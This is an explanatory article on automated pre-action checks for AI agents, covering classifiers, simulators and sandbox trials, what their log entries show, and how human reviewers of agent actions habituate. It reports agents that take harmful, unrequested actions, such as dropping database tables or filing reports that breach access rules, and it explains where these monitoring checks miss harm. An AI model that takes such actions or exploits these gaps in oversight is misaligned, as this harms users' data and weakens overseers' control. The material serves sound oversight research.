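# Automated pre-action checks treated as certification by reviewers and in assurance arguments

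## What a pre-action check does and what its log entry records

A pre-action check is an automated test of an action an AI agent proposes, run before the agent carries it out. If the check predicts or detects no harm, the action goes ahead and a log entry records the pass. A person who must approve the action may read the entry, the organisation may file it, and an engineer may later cite thousands of such entries as evidence that the system is safe. The conclusions they can draw depend on how the check works and what the entry records.

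An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by operating other software. The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a command, edit a file or query a database. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, executes the request and returns the result. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, explains that the harness also determines how much of its surroundings the agent can reach. Every tool call goes through the harness, so the check can run after the model writes the call and before the harness executes it. The harness can then execute the call, refuse it, or hold it for a reviewer, the person who approves or rejects the agent's actions.

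Suppose a retailer uses an agent to clean up its customer database. The agent finds 41,000 accounts with no order in three years, classes them as stale and proposes to delete them. The harness holds the deletion while a check runs, and the resulting log entry is "simulated, no harm predicted". The reviewer sees this entry on her screen with the request, just above the approve button.

### Kinds of check

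The simplest checks work from the text of the session. One example is "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is now the default on several of the company's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier placed between the agent and its riskier tool calls. The classifier is a language model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a call, and removes tool outputs because an attacker can plant instructions in them. The drawback is that, in the retailer's case, the classifier would have the user's request and the delete command but not the query result from which the agent picked the 41,000 accounts.

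Auto mode's classifier runs in two stages. The first is fast, gives only a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. The second is slower and produces written reasoning, but it runs only on actions the first stage flagged. Most actions clear the first stage, so most of the classifier's approvals have no written reasoning. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It has to ask before going beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a feature that sends these requests to a separate reviewing agent instead of to a person. OpenAI says the feature changes who reviews a request and does not itself grant permission. The reviewing agent receives the exact request and a condensed transcript that includes tool outputs. It can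 look things up with read-only commands, though it rarely does, and it returns a decision with a rationale.

Actions the sandbox already allows run without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewing agent. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. If the retailer's database were a file in the agent's own working folder, the deletion could run without review.

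Other checks try to get at the consequences of an action. One way is to have a language model forecast them. Researchers call a model in this role a world model; for software that an agent meets as text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define it as a function that takes the current state and a candidate action and returns a description of the state that would follow. SafePred, a check for agents that operate a computer through its screen, rests on such a model. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, give the model a description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, the proposed action, and a list of written safety policies. The model then

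- predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task,
- names the policies that the action would violate, with an explanation.

Before the action runs, a fixed rule turns the list of violated policies into a risk score, and the action passes if the score is at or below a preset threshold. The score reflects only harms that a policy covers. Chen and colleagues include a catch-all policy against straying from the user's goal, which covers some harms the other policies miss, but they acknowledge that vague policies can distort the risk judgement even when the model predicts the next state correctly.

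The remaining option is to run the action somewhere it can do no damage. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that does this for shell commands, the typed instructions coding agents use for much of their work. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, then runs the command in that container with the network switched off. It traces which files the command changes, which credentials it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request and decides whether to allow the command. If it does, the changes stay in place. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was blocked.

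One of their test cases resembles the customer records example. A user asks the agent to run a database migration with the command "make migrate". The command also drops three tables, which its text doesn't show. Claude Code's auto mode let it run. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the command was blocked because of this. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

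A trial still covers only one run under one set of conditions. Wu and colleagues point out that a tool whose effects depend on the time, chance or its environment may behave differently when it runs again, and that a rollback cannot undo anything that has left the container. Caper keeps the trial's result, so an allowed command does not have to run a second time. Checks on larger systems often have only a rough copy of the system. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents GuardedAct, a tool for repairing failures in cloud services. GuardedAct builds its replica from stubs, simple stand-ins for the real services. By default, it replays the latest five minutes of measurements and follows the effects of a repair for 60 simulated seconds. If the retailer's simulator looked only that far ahead, it would miss a billing job that needs the deleted accounts at the end of the month.

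### Four readings of one line

"Simulated, no harm predicted" is short enough for readers to take it in quite different ways:

- The check ran.
- This simulator, given these inputs, returned nothing above its threshold.
- Deleting the records is safe.
- Someone reviewed the deletion.

The log records that the check ran and that its result stayed under the threshold. It does not record whether the deletion is safe or whether anyone looked at it.

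*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a true statement about the simulator appears alongside a false one about safety. In the first, an agent in a simulated household has to pour water into a mug that stands next to a live power strip. The check blocks the pour and recommends switching the strip off. The strip has no switch the agent can use, so the agent proposes pouring again. This time the check identifies that the strip is still live but rates the hazard as manageable, with a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The pour goes ahead and fails the benchmark's safety test. A log that kept only the check's outcome would record this pour the same way as a harmless action, even though the check had found a hazard.

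The other case has no such warning. An agent drafts a compliance report and consults the world model before filing it, because filing is irreversible. The model finds no violations and returns a score of exactly zero. The agent files the report, and the benchmark's evaluator records a breach of an access rule.

To guard against this inference, Wu and colleagues instruct Caper's approving model that a command is not necessarily safe just because the trial recorded no network connections and no reads of credentials. A person who later reads the log line gets no such instruction. The vendors also give warnings in their documentation, if not in their logs. OpenAI states that Auto-review is not a deterministic guarantee of security, and Anthropic writes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

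Logs help show whether anyone reviewed an action, but only up to a point. Claude Code can export an event for every permission decision. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Claude Code, each event records the name of the tool, "accept" or "reject", and a source. When a person has just clicked "Yes" at a prompt, the source normally identifies a user's choice. When the decision was automatic, the source is "config", which covers project settings, a user's standing rules, company policy, the classifier, and tools that Claude Code treats as inherently safe. An "accept" from "config" therefore does not establish that a check ran. Recent versions add a field for the classifier's verdict, which does show whether a check ran, because Claude Code denies the call if the classifier gives no usable answer.

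The log can also record more about a block than about a pass. With detailed logging on, a block's entry can name the built-in rule behind it, such as data exfiltration. A pass's entry names no rule, and it omits the text of the command unless an administrator has turned detailed logging on. The equivalent event for Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, contains even less. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page lists the tool's name, the decision and its source, plus timestamps and identifiers for the session and user. From that event alone, an auditor could learn that a database tool had permission to run, but would need another source to find out which customer records it deleted.

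Some organisations keep more detailed records. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system for security teams that tries each containment command in a digital twin, a working copy of the network, and permanently adds the resulting impact report to the incident record. A later reader can examine the simulated effects, but the report only describes what happened in the twin.

### Two error rates from one table

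A harmful action that the check passes is a false negative. Two common ways of stating how frequent false negatives are can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same check on the same day. Suppose 200 of 100,000 proposed actions are harmful. These figures are invented, but the example's error rates are close to those Anthropic reports for auto mode, 17% of dangerous actions missed and 0.4% of harmless ones blocked.

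| | Check blocked it | Check passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Harmless actions | 400 | 99,400 | 99,800 |
| Total | 570 | 99,430 | 100,000 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that the check passed (30 out of 200, or 15%). The harm rate among passes, or false omission rate, is the share of passed actions that were harmful (30 out of 99,430, or about 1 in 3,300). Both rates count the same 30 actions, but the second is much lower because there were far more passed actions than harmful ones.

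They impress a reader so differently because 1 in 3,300 mostly reflects how rarely the agent proposed harmful actions. Without any check, 200 of the 100,000 actions would have done harm, or 1 in 500, so even a useless check that returned "no harm predicted" for every action would have been right 99.8% of the time. The real check improves on 1 in 500 by a factor of between six and seven.

The dependence is easy to write down. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, m the miss rate, and f the share of harmless actions that the check wrongly blocks. Then

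harm rate among passes = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With p = 0.002, m = 0.15 and f = 0.004, this gives the table's harm rate of 1 in 3,300 among passes. Now suppose that one in ten proposed bulk deletions of customer data is harmful, and that the check has the same error rates on these as on other actions. The harm rate among passes then rises to about 1 in 61. The reviewer with the 41,000 accounts on her screen needs a figure like this one for bulk deletions, not an average that includes all the agent's file reads and test runs.

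How reliable the check looks also depends on a person's role. A reviewer who handles 50 passed actions a day would meet a harmful one about every 66 working days, so the check would look close to perfect to her. Whoever is accountable for the damage must explain 30 harmful actions that passed the check for every 100,000 actions the agent proposes.

Overall accuracy, perhaps the figure people look at first, is a worse guide than either. The check in the table judges 99.57% of the actions correctly, but a useless check that passes everything would score higher, at about 99.8%. Zhao and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they tested seven prediction models on recorded agent sessions. Accuracy could stay fairly high while the models missed many of the risky actions, because most actions were harmless.

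All of this assumes that someone knows which actions were harmful. The log records only the totals in the table's bottom row, 570 blocks and 99,430 passes, and the 30 harmful actions that passed have the same entry as the 99,400 harmless ones. Those totals are what a company has available when it writes an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some required property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The retailer might claim in its assurance case that the agent does not delete records the firm has to keep, and cite the 99,430 passes as evidence.

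## How well people review agent actions when no check result is shown

How much a passed check can harm review depends on how good the review would have been without it. If the retailer's reviewer skips reading the deletion request because the log shows a pass, the harm is much greater when she would otherwise have read it closely and stopped it than when she would have clicked "approve" anyway. In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it also published an experiment that measures how well people review actions when no check result is shown.

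### The planted-command study

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment where permission prompts asked them to approve commands without showing a simulation result or classifier verdict. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

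Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only 6 that it let through. With this many testers, chance would shift the testers' rejection rate by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rejection rate stayed level regardless of session length.

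Each tester met only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not say how many testers had answered 50 prompts before the swap, or whether the timing of the swap was random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so part of the drop may have occurred because more of the testers who reached prompt 50 were fast clickers, not because individual testers lost attention. Still, earlier research on warnings would predict a loss of attention.

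### Why attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), two studies of developers, cite older research in which people paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them.

Permission prompts are well suited to producing this effect because they look alike whatever command they contain, and almost every approval turns out fine. If one proposed action in 500 is harmful, as in the invented example above, a reviewer who handles 50 unchecked actions a day sees a harmful one about once every ten working days. Reading each prompt takes the same effort and almost never reveals a problem. After a while she responds to the look of the prompt and hardly notices the command inside it.

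Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher because the answers were self-reported.

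Tiredness and deadlines can have the same effect as habituation, and the planted-command study cannot separate the three. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) offers a reason why one alarming command may not break the habit. Routine decisions encourage fast, automatic thinking, and people do not easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task.

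### What approval rates can and cannot show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 93%. The company accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex.

They may well do so, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it. Let p be the share of prompts that are for harmful actions, c the share of harmful actions the reviewer rejects, and r the share of harmless ones she rejects, perhaps because the command is clumsy or she has changed her mind. Then

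approval rate = 1 − pc − (1 − p)r

With p = 0.002 and r = 0.03, a reviewer who catches every harmful action approves 96.8% of prompts, and one who catches none approves 97.0%. Harmful actions are so rare that catching them barely changes the approval rate.

The rise from 93% to 97% has the same problem. It could mean that users pay less attention or that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with an agent, since a decline may be a sign of growing acquiescence, but a better agent would also produce a decline. They also suggest planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, which avoids this ambiguity. Anthropic's experiment did essentially that, so its 13.6% is better evidence of how well people review than the 97%.

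The approval rate also excludes actions that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. In those sessions, a pass from an automated check would not replace routine approval, because users were not being asked to approve actions.

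However, rejecting a prompt is only one way to intervene. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of the people behind the 97% approval rate may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which the rate would not capture. Interrupting the agent can help when a task drifts off course over an hour, but not when a deletion finishes in a second.

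### Why plans get more scrutiny

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts a larger task. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they are evidently willing to refuse the agent's requests in some circumstances.

Reviewers see plans far less often than commands, so repetition dulls their attention less. Plans are also easier to judge. In the retailer's case, a plan might read "delete all accounts with no order in three years", and the reviewer could object that the firm has to keep some of those records. The command that carries out the plan might be a single line with a table name and a cut-off date, and she would have to work out which customers it covers before she could raise the same objection.

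Developers also have a practical reason to read plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from one large technology company. It reports that they put effort into planning with the agent because it saved them review and repair later, and that they rarely watched the agent's actions as it worked.

Reviewers mostly want a plan to produce a good result, and safety is a smaller part of that. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Many rejections are therefore likely to be requests for a better plan. Anthropic's training material advises engineers to question a plan and revise it until a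 colleague who never saw the conversation could work from it, so engineers who follow this advice will send back plenty of plans that contain nothing dangerous.

So the gap between 39% and 3% does not mean that people are thirteen times as vigilant about plans. People who read the plan closely may even see the later commands as already settled. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

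Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and the difference from other developers was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This association remained after an adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely.

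### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic ran the planted-command study, makes the classifier that performed best in it, and published the result to support a product decision. It does not say who chose the dangerous commands. If its own staff did, they may have picked the kinds of danger they had built the classifier to recognise. Consistent with this, the classifier scored higher in the study (89%) than on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped (83%), but 52 cases are too few to draw much from the difference.

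It is also unclear how much the testers knew about code, which matters because someone who cannot read a shell command is unlikely to notice that it is dangerous. They are described as "professional testers" in the text of the announcement, but as "paid developers" in the chart's caption, as reproduced by software developer Simon Willison (2026) on his weblog.

The testers were not working on their own code, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the commands. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful. Anthropic also described the planted commands as "clearly dangerous", whereas harmful actions in real work tend to look like part of the job, as the deletion of 41,000 "stale" accounts does. These differences have opposite effects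 on how well people review, and the published results don't show which effect is larger.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers rejected ordinary prompts, which is a more basic gap. A tester who rejected one prompt in seven at random would catch about 14% of the dangerous commands without reading any of them. Claude Code users reject about 3% of prompts in everyday work. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts at a similar rate, the 13.6% reflects some real detection, but the 5% after 50 prompts is not far above what rejecting at random at that rate would achieve.

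Independent studies make it plausible that people miss a lot when they review agent actions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed. However, those participants were using the agent's work, not answering permission prompts.

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers when they answer prompts one by one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or deny every action of an assistant over a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

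Several features of the set-up made the participants' job easier. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single bad command in a whole session. There were only 18 prompts, too few for much habituation, and each described the action in plain language. The participants had also just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do in similar cases. Approval depended heavily on the action, as 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport unasked, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an 80-person experiment on the design of approval screens, in which participants using a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe.

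The rate at which people catch harmful actions therefore varies. The retailer's reviewer is probably nearer the bottom of the range on an ordinary afternoon, because harm is rare in her work and prompts are frequent. She might do better on this request, since it involves deletion. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

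However, people's descriptions of their own care are a weak guide to what they catch. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects. Many had checked the output, but with generic checks that could not have exposed the fault.

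### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review between May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

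Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested. Because these were real projects with real consequences, the comparison avoids the experiment's main weakness.

A different weakness of this comparison is that sessions were not randomly assigned to auto mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Either difference would produce a gap even if the classifier and the human reviewers were equally good.

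The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 63 in each mode that contained serious harm. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share with serious harm would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because the agent's blocked attempts also looked suspicious, the share would be 2.4%. These match the published percentages, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. The bias could just as well run the other way. Auto mode sessions may be longer and so give the agent more chances to do harm, in which case auto mode's true advantage would be larger than the published difference.

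Also, a person may not have approved every harmful action in the manual group. Users' standing rules let some commands run without a prompt, and auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so some of the difference between the groups may come from commands that no reviewer saw. The result is consistent with weak human review but doesn't show how weak it is, and the planted commands are stronger evidence.

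### What there is for a pass to displace

None of Anthropic's testers saw a check result, so their 13.6% reflects weak review rather than automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated result instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Some may have approved the command because they trusted the agent that seemed to propose it, but that is different from trusting a check's verdict. The experiment had no second group that saw a verdict of "no harm predicted", so it cannot show whether one would have made the testers even less careful.

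Review rates without a check result help put a limit on the loss. In the worked example, the check passed 30 harmful actions out of 100,000 proposed. If a person reviewed all the passed actions without knowing that they had passed, she would stop about 4 of the 30 at the testers' average rate, 1 or 2 at their rate after 50 prompts, and about 18 at the rate of Yan's participants. All three figures assume that people spot the harmful actions a check misses as easily as other harmful actions, which may not be true.

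If a log entry stops a reviewer from looking, she misses at most the problems she would have caught without it. That is very few for a tired reviewer late in a long session, but considerably more for someone who reads each request carefully. Anthropic conceded when it first described auto mode that for such a person the classifier is "arguably a regression".

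## How a passing result changes what a reviewer does

Measuring how a passing result affects reviewers requires comparing people who see an automated result with people who see none, on problems the automated system missed. The best comparisons come from medicine, where software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and marks suspicious areas on scans. As in the review of an agent's action, a person makes the final decision, and the software sometimes reports nothing when there is a problem.

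### From a result to a missed problem

Automation bias can affect both how a reviewer searches for evidence and how she weighs it. The definition used in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) emphasises the search, which a person may cut short or skip. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that people discount contradictory information, so a person may give too little weight to evidence she already has.

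A passing result can lead a reviewer to miss a problem or to dismiss one she finds. Suppose the retailer's request to delete 41,000 accounts arrives with no check result. The reviewer has to work out for herself whether the deletion is safe, so she opens ten accounts, looks for unpaid refunds and warranty claims, and asks whether the firm has to keep any of the records for tax. If the request instead arrives marked "simulated, no harm predicted", she already has an answer, and each further check seems less likely to find anything, so she opens one account instead of ten. If that account has a live warranty claim, she may not notice it, or she may assume that the simulation took it into account.

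Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake that people make when they rely on automated systems. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, such as rejecting a harmless deletion because the check flagged it. Approving a harmful deletion after a pass is more like an omission error, because the reviewer has no specific warning to examine. It could arguably count as a commission error too, since "no harm predicted" can look like advice to approve.

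A wrong flag usually gives the reviewer something specific to verify. If the check reports that a deletion affects accounts with open refunds, she can look up the refunds and find that there are none. To dispute a pass, she first has to think of a harm the check might have missed and then look for it, which is most of the work of reviewing the action from scratch.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that people gain most from automated output they can check easily, such as a marked region on a scan. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this hypothesis. The 2,784 participants, who worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If effort matters this much, a pass is an awkward result to verify, because it covers the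 whole action and doesn't show the reviewer which part to check first.

### The prescribing experiment

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines in a simulated hospital system. Each student worked through nine patient scenarios. Every scenario listed three or eight medicines, one of which was unsafe for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

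Each student worked under three conditions:

- With correct support, an alert appeared when the student entered the unsafe medicine.
- With incorrect support, no alert appeared for the unsafe medicine, and a false alert appeared for a safe one.
- With no support, the software checked nothing, and the students knew this.

In every condition, the students could look up the information they needed in a drug reference. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

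| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the student missed the unsafe medicine (omission errors) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Scenarios in which the student withheld a safe medicine (commission errors) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Prescribing errors of all kinds | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Correct support cut the total number of errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised it by 86.6%. Most of that increase came from the false alerts, so the 86.6% is a poor guide to what a pass does. Compared with no support, incorrect support added 205 commission errors and 118 omission errors, while other mistakes, mostly slips in copying out the prescription, fell by 46. The increase per scenario is also somewhat smaller than 86.6%, because the researchers left out scenarios in which a planned interruption never occurred, and more of these were in the no-support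 condition.

The omission errors better approximate the effect of a passing result. Students missed 49.1% of the unsafe medicines when they knew that no software was checking, and 77.8% when the software was on but raised no alert about them. Lyell and colleagues describe this as 28.7% more missed errors, but the figure is in percentage points, and the relative increase is 58%.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, draws on logs of when students opened the drug reference and for how long. In the scenarios where they used it, they spent 34% of their time in it without software support, 26.6% with incorrect support and 18.2% with correct support. Part of that reduction is sensible, since a student who has just had a correct alert has less left to find. But students were also less likely to open the entry for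 the unsafe medicine when the software had failed to flag it than when there was no software, and those who did not open it generally missed more errors.

In the analysis, 35% of participants without support and 46% of those with incorrect support missed the error even though they had opened the reference that would have exposed it. Earlier researchers called this "looking but not seeing". The logs do not record whether these students overlooked the warning or read it and decided it did not matter.

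Omission errors increased by about the same amount for long and short lists of medicines, which suggests that having too much to do was not the main reason students relied on the software. An earlier analysis of the experiment found that students who made omission errors had a lower mental load than those who did not. They seem to have put in less effort, perhaps because the task looked finished.

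The 28.7 points are an uncertain estimate of what a pass does. When support was off, the researchers advised students to use the drug reference to find errors, which may have made them more careful than people without software normally are. Incorrect support also always came with a false alert. Some students may have dealt with that alert and felt they had done their checking, while others may have realised from it that the software was unreliable. The participants were also students, with no real patients at risk.

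The prescribing software also displayed nothing when it missed an error. An explicit message such as "Simulated, no harm predicted" might reassure a reviewer more than the absence of an alert, but the experiment did not test this.

### Scans the software reported as clear

Experienced radiologists are also affected when software misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors, so Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

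In another experiment, radiologists seem to have dropped suspicions they would otherwise have acted on because of a negative AI result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. Three radiologists read them in pairs without AI, discussed any case that either reader had flagged, and repeated the process with AI after a six-week break. The AI gave each examination a score and marked suspicious areas.

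The radiologists found 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and 284 with it. With AI, they found 16 cancers that they had missed the first time, but missed 39 that they had found. The 39 missed cancers are more informative, because the same team had already shown that it could detect them.

Almost all the changes in individual readings were from suspicious to clear. In one of the two reading positions, radiologists changed 66 examinations from suspicious to clear and only 2 the other way. In the other position, the figures were 102 and 4. Of the examinations changed to clear, 25 of the 66 and 32 of the 102 came from women who had cancer. Nearly all of them had received a 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion at the first reading. The radiologists rarely changed their minds about findings they had rated 4 or 5.

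A negative result therefore seems to matter most when the reader is unsure. This is a problem when reviewing an agent's actions, because the reviewer's only warning may be a vague feeling that "stale" is an odd word for a customer with a five-year warranty.

The AI also helped the radiologists. With it, they would have recalled 53 healthy women for further tests instead of 124, and the average time for two readers to examine a case fell from 21 seconds to 13. Whether these benefits justify detecting 23 fewer cancers depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

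The size of the effect is specific to this set-up. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, in which cancer is rare, but used it on a group in which half the women had cancer. The session with AI always came second, and two of the three readers co-wrote the study.

A better-known mammography experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, shows how strongly people can follow a wrong suggestion. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists first saw ten cases with correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 40 cases, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The researchers had made up the suggestions and presented them as coming from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers classified 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

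These drops overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the starting figures include the benefit of correct ones. Readers given no suggestion would have performed somewhere in between. The cancers that the AI failed to flag are a closer match to the retailer's case, because this experiment gave readers a specific category to accept or reject.

Teaching people about AI does not reliably prevent the effect. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who received advice from a language model with errors planted in it still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped.

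### AI omission trust

In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert, or a low-risk score, as positive evidence of safety, whatever the system's miss rate. They based the concept on existing theory and published research, collected no new data, and say that further work is needed to establish whether it can be measured separately from related biases.

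They distinguish AI omission trust from automation bias, which they limit to cases where the system makes a recommendation that a person can evaluate. Lyell and colleagues use a wider definition that already includes omission errors. Under that definition, AI omission trust looks more like an explanation of one part of automation bias than a separate phenomenon.

The explanation helps separate reasonable trust from excessive trust. A pass from a decent check is evidence of safety, and a reviewer would be wrong to ignore it, but how much it should reassure her depends on the check's miss rate. In the earlier example of bulk deletions, where the check missed 15% of harmful actions, a pass left a 1 in 61 chance of harm. If the check missed 60%, the chance would be about 1 in 16. A reviewer who knew the miss rate would examine the action much more carefully in the second case, while someone showing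 AI omission trust would feel equally reassured in both. The retailer's reviewer could not make this adjustment because the log entry does not include the miss rate.

People may assume that the miss rate is low. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists use commercial AI software to look for bulging blood vessels on brain scans. In their feedback, many of the radiologists trusted that the software's makers must have designed it to miss very little, and they showed little concern about what it might overlook. This is only feedback from a small group, but it is the kind of assumption that Karraz and Shahin have in mind.

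They also predict that this trust grows as a system builds a good record. That would apply to agents too. In the earlier example, a reviewer who handles 50 passed actions a day meets a harmful one about every 66 working days, so she learns from nearly all her experience that a pass means safety. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which more accurate automation led to more automation bias.

Other parts of the proposal fit hospitals better than agents. Karraz and Shahin argue that harm from a missing alert leaves no trace of the AI in the record, because the system produced no output. A pre-action check logs its pass, so an investigator can at least find out that the check missed the harm. They also argue that a missing alert gives no opportunity to ask for the person's own judgement first. When a reviewer has to approve each action, a designer could ask for that judgement at the approval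 step.

### Passing checks on a coding agent's work

The coding-agent experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* comes closer to the work of a software reviewer. Its 36 participants asked an agent to write small pieces of a program and could submit the code only after it passed a set of automated checks. The researchers told them the checks covered basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. In 71 of the tasks with usable results, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks did not catch.

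Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence was little help in telling good reviews from bad ones.

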